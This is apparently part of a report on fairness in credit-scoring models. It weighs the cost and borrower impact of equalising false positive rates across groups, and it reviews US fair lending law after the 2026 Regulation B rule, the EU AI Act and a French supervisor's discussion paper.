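Kozodoi and colleagues found much higher costs. They tested eight methods on seven loan data sets of 1,000 to 307,511 applications, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. The table gives the average change from an ordinary model built to maximise profit. The "error gap" combines the group differences in false positive and false negative rates, so it does not measure false positive rate parity alone.

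| Method | Profit | Error gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training data | −23% | −61% |
| Transforming the inputs to hide group membership | −11% | −5% |
| Penalty during training | −4% | −9% |
| Second model that guesses the group | −14% | −3% |
| Limit on the ratio between groups during training | −7% | +21% |
| Changing decisions on borderline applicants | −31% | −75% |
| Hardt and colleagues' equalised-odds method | −60% | +11% |
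| Recalibrating the score within each group | −27% | +108% |

The most surprising result is that Hardt and colleagues' method lost the most profit and widened the gap it was meant to close. One possible reason is that some groups were tiny. In the smallest data set, each batch of loans used to set the cut-offs contained only about 23 applicants under 25, far too few to estimate two error rates. Small groups cannot explain poor results in the largest data sets, however. Because the method equalises both error rates, its 60 per cent loss of profit is not an estimate of what equalising false positive rates alone would cost.

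Kozodoi and colleagues then looked for the best combinations of profit and fairness that any method had achieved. Getting the error gap below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9 per cent of profit, while eliminating it cost more than 35 per cent. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level quite cheaply.

That conclusion depends on accepting a gap of 0.2 as reasonable. The lender in the running example refuses 10 per cent of A's repayers and 20 per cent of B's. Its error gap on this measure is 0.1, so it would meet the standard without changing anything. The researchers also picked the best combinations after seeing the test results. A real lender would have to choose a method in advance and would probably do worse.

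Their assumptions about profit differ sharply from those of Meursault and colleagues. A repaid loan earns 26.6 per cent of the amount lent, and a default loses only 27.5 per cent on average, because more than half of defaulters eventually repay in full. The break-even default risk is therefore about 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the other study. As printed, the profit formula also counts the interest lost by refusing a repayer twice, once by leaving it out of the lender's income and again as a charge, which would raise the break-even risk to about 66 per cent. Few lenders would accept applicants this risky, so the percentages are a poor guide to what equalising the rates would cost an ordinary bank.

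The comparison is more useful for ranking criteria. Models with smaller gaps in refusal rates nearly always had smaller gaps in error rates (a rank correlation of 0.95), and smaller gaps of either kind tended to go with lower profits. Models with more similar predictive values across groups tended to earn slightly more. A lender that pursues only profit is therefore unlikely to reach equal error rates.

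### A European lender's applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) uses 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, 15.2 per cent of which ended in default within a year. The lender did not record ethnicity, so the study infers a disadvantaged group from surnames and postcodes. With a logistic regression that left out group membership, the false positive rate was 16.5 percentage points higher for this group. (The study counts approval as positive and reports a true positive rate 16.5 points lower.)

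Reweighting roughly halved the gap and lowered the model's score for ranking applicants only from 0.734 to 0.723, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Changing a neural network's decisions on borderline applicants cut its gap by about 45 per cent. The study concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than many people assume. It does not measure profit, though, and a small fall in ranking ability can lose the lender money if it occurs among applicants near the cut-off.

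Some of the figures are also incompatible. The study reports that the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 5.7 points lower than the other group's, and 0.67 times as high. These figures imply approval rates of about 12 and 17 per cent. Since 85 per cent of applicants repaid, a lender that approved so few would be right at most a third of the time, but the study gives an accuracy of 78.5 per cent. The model's mean squared error of 0.162, which the study describes as good, is worse than the 0.129 that a lender would get by assigning everyone the average risk of 15.2 per cent. These problems make the study weak evidence that the gap can be closed with little loss.

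### Whether the new borrowers gain

An approval can harm a borrower who then defaults. Besides a damaged credit record, the Philadelphia Fed lists aggressive debt collection and court action as possible consequences of default. The people who default on the new loans belong to the group that parity is supposed to help.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this through credit scores. In their model, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by g points and defaulting lowers it by d points. For someone with default risk r, the expected change is

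(1 − r)g − rd

which is positive when r is below g ÷ (g + d). This is the borrower's break-even risk, and it has the same form as the lender's. The average change for a group adds up these expected changes for everyone who gets a loan and divides by the size of the group. People whom the lender refuses keep the same score.

If the lender's break-even risk is no higher than the borrower's, a single profit-maximising cut-off cannot lower a group's average score, because the lender approves only people who can expect to gain. Equalising false positive rates pushes one group's cut-off beyond the lender's break-even point, and possibly beyond the borrower's. Liu and colleagues show that the group's average score can then rise, stay the same or fall. Equalising refusal rates can also have any of these effects, and in some cases it lowers the average when equalising false positive rates does not.

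All of this can happen in the two-class example. Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score. The table gives the average change for all 1,000 of B's applicants.

| Points lost on default | Borrower's break-even risk | One cut-off | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | +21.3 | +22.8 |
| 150 | 25% | +20.0 | +16.8 |
| 300 | 14% | +16.3 | −1.2 |

The lender's decisions are the same in every row, and only the penalty for default changes. With a penalty of 100 points, parity helps group B. With 150 points, B's average score still rises, but by less than it would under a single cut-off, which Liu and colleagues call "relative harm". With 300 points, B's average score falls, which they call "active harm".

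The result also depends on whether the predicted risks are accurate. With a penalty of 150 points, a loan to someone with a 30 per cent risk of default lowers their expected score by 10 points. If the lender has overestimated the risk and it is really 20 per cent, the same loan raises their expected score by 10 points. Liu and colleagues find that parity does harm in fewer cases when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. The argument for separate cut-offs is therefore stronger when a gap in predicted risk between groups comes from poor information than when it reflects accurately measured differences.

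They also propose an alternative to parity, in which the lender gives up some profit to make the loans that most raise the disadvantaged group's average score. It would lend to more of the group than a profit-maximising lender would, but not to people who are unlikely to benefit. This requires a reliable estimate of how each loan would affect the borrower, which is harder to obtain than a false positive rate.

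The model probably understates the harm of refusal, because it leaves out the repayment record a refused applicant never gets to build. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that wrongful refusals appear in their model only as a growing difference between groups, although they show how to count this harm directly. A credit score is also a narrow measure of welfare, because it doesn't include the value of what the borrower bought with the loan.

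Meursault and colleagues count people who get a loan and repay it as winners, and people who get one and default as losers. By their figures, equalising the rates creates about five new winners for each new loser in lower-income areas. In the two-class example, the ratio is only 2.3 to 1. The new loans do more good than harm overall only if the harm from one default is less than the combined benefit of about five repaid loans, or 2.3 in the example. Neither ratio accounts for interest rates, and Meursault and colleagues accept that someone approved on much harsher terms may be no better off.

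Harm can also build up over time. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lender that approves two groups at equal rates when it launches its system, although one group starts with lower credit scores. Defaults then lower that group's scores further, which affects the next round of decisions. How quickly this happens depends partly on the lender's cut-off and partly on how far a default lowers a score, which the lender does not control. *FairSense* notes that a developer may find such effects hard to foresee when designing the system. Decisions can also change who applies. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model by Zhang and colleagues in which a group's future size depends on how many of its members remain customers. If refusals drive people away, a lender that measures only its current applicants will not count the people who left.

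None of these works follows real people who got a loan only because a lender relaxed its cut-off. To find out whether such borrowers gain, a researcher would have to compare their debts, credit scores and access to credit a few years later with those of similar people who just missed out. A lender that draws lots among applicants with the same score would create this comparison automatically, since only chance would decide which of them got a loan.

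## What lending law and supervisors ask about the gap

Neither American federal credit law nor the European Union's AI Act requires lenders to have equal false positive rates across groups. American lenders that test their models for discrimination have mostly compared approval rates instead. Giving racial groups separate cut-offs to close a gap in false positive rates can itself be illegal.

### How American lenders test a model

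The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in consumer and business credit on grounds including race, sex, religion, national origin and age. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by including race in a credit model. Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

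The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the act. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B described an "effects test" for disparate impact. Under this test, a practice could be illegal if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a practice with a less unequal effect could reasonably have met that need equally well.

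For the first step, lenders usually compute the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. Green writes in *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending* that many lenders look more closely when the ratio falls below 80 or 90 per cent, though neither figure is a legal limit. The 80 per cent threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in employment guidelines. In the running example, the lender approves 70 per cent of group B and 85 per cent of group A, a ratio of 82 per cent.

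The last step of the effects test gives lenders a reason to search for a "less discriminatory alternative". The lender builds many versions of its model, with different inputs or settings, and looks for one that predicts about as well but affects groups less unequally. The lender uses group data to compare the versions, but the chosen model applies the same formula and cut-off to everyone.

Green, a data scientist who worked on algorithmic fairness at the CFPB, proposes a way to include false positive rates in this search and defines them as this report does.

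| Lowest approval ratio | What the lender does | Role of the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | Searches for a model with a higher ratio | Monitored only |
| 80 to 90% | Searches for a model with a higher ratio | Limits how much any group's rate may worsen |
| Above 90% | Nothing, or searches for a model with a smaller gap in false positive rates | Main target of any search, as long as the ratio stays above 90% |

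In the middle tier, the lender decides in advance how much the approval ratio must improve to justify a given rise in another group's false positive rate. Suppose it requires at least two points of improvement for each point of increase. It could then accept a model that raises B's ratio by four points and another group's false positive rate by one, but it would reject a model that raises the ratio by five points and the false positive rate by four.

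The two measures often improve or worsen together. In the earlier variation, better predictions cut B's false positive rate from 20 to 10 per cent and raised its approval ratio from 82 to 92 per cent. But the measures can conflict. Suppose a third group, C, has 950 repayers and 50 defaulters, and the model flags 114 of the repayers and 20 of the defaulters. The lender approves 86.6 per cent of C, slightly more than of A, so C's approval ratio raises no concern. However, C's false positive rate is 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for A.

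### Approval rates or accuracy

Green regards the choice between these measures as a question of values. Critics of approval ratios say the ratios reflect differences in income and wealth that lenders did not create, and would rather compare applicants with similar credit scores. Others reply that past discrimination lowered some people's scores, so comparing people with similar scores hides that harm.

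That reply is weaker against false positive rates, which are based on whether people repaid. Green accepts that even the strongest advocates of combating historic discrimination would probably want a model to identify actual defaulters accurately. But lenders still have to guess whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Green would usually put approval rates first in lending decisions because access to credit is important to people's finances. But a lender can improve its approval ratio without approving any more repayers. In the running example, approving 130 more members of B would raise the ratio to 90 per cent. If all 130 came from the 280 defaulters whom the model had flagged, B's false positive rate would still be 20 per cent. Green expects most newly approved applicants to be close to the cut-off and unlikely to default. This is reasonable for a finely graded score but less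 so for a crude one.

One argument for comparing repayers across groups comes from the text of Regulation B, whose stated purpose is to promote the availability of credit to all creditworthy applicants, regardless of race, sex and other protected characteristics. If "creditworthy" means that someone would repay, the lender in the running example refuses creditworthy people twice as often in group B as in group A.

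"Creditworthy" could also mean that someone's risk looks acceptable when they apply. The old provision on the effects test referred to "a creditor's determination of creditworthiness", which fits this meaning better because a lender has to decide before it knows whether the applicant will repay. Under this meaning, a lender that applies one cut-off to accurate estimates of risk treats creditworthy applicants equally, even if its false positive rates differ between groups.

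### Why separate cut-offs are legally risky

With the earlier cut-offs of 19 per cent for group A and 25 per cent for group B, an applicant with a 22 per cent risk of default gets a loan in group B but not in group A. If the groups are defined by race or sex, the lender has treated the applicant from group A worse because of a protected characteristic. The lender risks liability for disparate treatment even though it meant to make its decisions fairer.

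Using neighbourhood or another stand-in for race may not remove the risk. Under the commentary in force since July 2026, a lender can break the law by using a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. This could cover a lender that relaxed its cut-off in certain postcodes to approve more Black applicants. Someone might also challenge a search for a less discriminatory model on this ground, because the lender chooses the model partly for its effect on a group. That would be harder to argue, since every applicant still faces the same rule.

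The act lets lenders set up special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit on special terms to an economically disadvantaged class of people or to meet special social needs. Under the old Regulation B, a for-profit lender could define the class by race or sex if its members would probably not have received the credit under the lender's usual standards, or would have received it on worse terms. Within such a programme, the lender could therefore have accepted some members of group B at a higher predicted risk.

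The 2026 rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. According to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a programme based on another protected characteristic needs evidence that each participant would otherwise have been denied credit because of that characteristic. The requirements for non-profit programmes and programmes authorised by law did not change. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the CFPB cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, and was concerned that for-profit programmes based on race or sex might violate constitutional equal protection.

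### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order to end the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that this liability violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment because it pushes organisations to adopt race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes. The order gave the heads of the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies that enforce credit law 45 days to act. It also required the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors.

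The CFPB published its final rule amending Regulation B, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The regulation had endorsed the effects test, but it now reads: "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The CFPB adopted the proposal largely unchanged. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, counts roughly 64,500 comments on it, most of them opposed.

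In August 2026 the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper American Banker.

The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), the CFPB's view is that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in 2015, has broader wording that also makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" housing. The law firm WilmerHale (2016) noted that the credit act has no similar phrase. At that time, though, no federal appeals court had rejected disparate impact claims under the credit act.

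NCLC, which opposes the rule, replies that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case behind the effects test. That reply is weaker than it looks, because the words come from the Court's opinion and the employment statute separately covers practices that "adversely affect" someone's status as an employee.

NCLC's better evidence is the congressional reports from the 1970s, which endorsed the effects test for credit. NCLC adds that regulators of both parties accepted the test for decades, and that Congress amended the act several times without rejecting it. A court that gives a statute's text more weight than its history could still agree with the CFPB.

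Courts will decide for themselves what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) means, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The ruling helps opponents of the new rule, but it also means the old regulation could not have settled the question in their favour. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes the likely result as unclear.

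Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, did not properly assess the costs and benefits, and skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses. It also argues that parts of the rule contradict the act and that the acting director had no authority to issue it. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending.

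The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. NCLC, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, set out their case in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The plaintiffs say that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms in products that use AI, and that the CFPB has removed protections people still need. These are mainly reasons the old rule was useful. To win, the plaintiffs will also have to show that the new rule is unlawful.

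### What American lenders still have to consider

Disparate impact claims remain possible for mortgages and other loans that are secured by a home or used to buy or improve one. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, a borrower's protection against disparate impact depends largely on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Mississippi has no credit discrimination statute, so a borrower there with a disparate impact claim over a credit card would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the federal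 act.

If the law prohibits only disparate treatment, a gap in false positive rates is weak evidence of illegality, because using the same cut-off for everyone can produce a gap without any intent to disadvantage a group. The gap might still lead an investigator to examine the model's inputs and find a proxy for group membership that the lender chose on purpose.

### The AI Act and credit scoring

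The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as "high-risk", partly because they can perpetuate past discrimination. Systems used to detect fraud are excluded. The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The act does not specify which measure of fairness to use. European standards bodies are writing more detailed rules, but these will cover many industries and are unlikely to settle questions specific to lending.

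These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them because the technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scores. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by then is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A lender that retrains an older model will therefore need to work out whether the change counts as substantial.

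Older European rules on consumer credit require lenders to check whether a borrower can repay, mainly to protect people from debts they cannot afford. In this report's terms, those rules are meant to limit false negatives, while the AI Act's concern with exclusion is about false positives. A European lender that relaxes its cut-off to wrongly refuse fewer people has to consider both kinds of error.

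### The French supervisor's discussion paper

Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, offer banks more specific advice. They work for the ACPR, the French authority that supervises banks and insurers, but the paper is a basis for consultation, not the authority's official position. It draws on 2025 workshops with banks and insurers, which wanted clearer guidance from supervisors.

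The paper illustrates the choice of measure with 100 applicants from group A, 80 of whom would repay, and 100 from group B, 50 of whom would. It treats approval as the positive outcome, so the false positive rates below are 100 per cent minus its true positive rates.

| What the lender equalises | A's false positive rate | B's false positive rate | Defaulters approved, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 25% | 0% | 0 / 10 |
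| Both error rates (equalised odds) | 10% | 10% | 2 / 5 |
| Predictive values | 5% | 24% | 4 / 2 |

(For equal approval rates, the paper prints a true positive rate of 80 per cent for B, but in its own example the lender approves all 50 of B's repayers, which makes the rate 100 per cent.)

Chhun and colleagues suggest that a lender choose a fairness criterion by asking three questions. The first is whether the law requires equal approval rates, and they conclude that French and European law does not seem to do so anywhere in finance. The second is how much the groups' default rates differ. If the rates are far apart, equal approval rates are a poor fit, and equal predictive values may exclude many people in the group with more defaults, so equalised odds can be the better choice. The third is why the rates differ. The case for equalised odds is stronger if the differences come from historical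 inequality that the lender does not want to reproduce, but equal predictive values make more sense if they reflect risks that the lender thinks it should take into account.

The last question is whether the lender cares more about prudence or inclusion. Equal predictive values suit a lender that mainly wants its approvals to be reliable. Equal error rates suit one that mainly wants to avoid shutting out people who would repay. (The paper prints "sufficiency", its term for equal predictive values, beside both aims, but the surrounding argument shows that it means equal error rates for inclusion.)

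This advice is hard to follow. The paper accepts that equalising error rates generally requires different cut-offs for different groups, and that using group membership so openly can raise legal questions. European law treats a decision based explicitly on a protected characteristic as direct discrimination. In 2011 the EU's highest court ruled against insurance prices based on gender, even where statistics supported them. On the paper's reading, the ruling restricts the inputs to a pricing model but does not require men and women to pay the same on average. A bank might therefore face less legal risk if it narrowed the gap while training its model, so that the model did not need an applicant's group to make a decision.

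The paper is more useful on how to estimate a gap. It recommends reporting a confidence interval for every figure and stating the method used. If the lender trains its own model, it should repeat the training with different random starting points and report how much the result varies. For any group in which it finds no significant gap, the lender should also report the smallest gap the test could have detected.

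That last requirement prevents a lender from treating a lack of data as proof of fairness. Suppose group A has 9,000 repayers and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. If group B has 1,600 repayers, a test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 2.4 percentage points. If group B has only 100 repayers, the gap would have to be about 9 percentage points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

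Chhun and colleagues also see no scientific basis for a universal threshold such as four-fifths. They think such a threshold can be unsuitable when approval rates are very high or very low. They recommend judging the size of a gap in context, together with its margin of error and practical consequences. They also encourage lenders to test combinations of characteristics, such as young women, because the workshop participants looked almost exclusively at one characteristic at a time.

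To measure the gap, a lender needs to know each borrower's group. Most of the institutions in the workshops recorded gender, age and place of residence. European data protection law treats gender and age as ordinary personal data, so a bank that records them can already compare false positive rates for women and men, or for younger and older borrowers. Ethnic origin, religion and health are sensitive data, which a lender generally may not process without a specific exemption.

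The AI Act has such an exemption for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. The paper describes a wider version as still under discussion, but the amending law has since extended the exemption to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and Orrick lists safeguards such as trying non-sensitive or synthetic data first, restricting access and deleting the data promptly. The exemption allows a lender to test for bias by ethnic origin but does not require it to. To run such a test, a bank that has never asked its customers about their origin would still have to ask them or estimate it.
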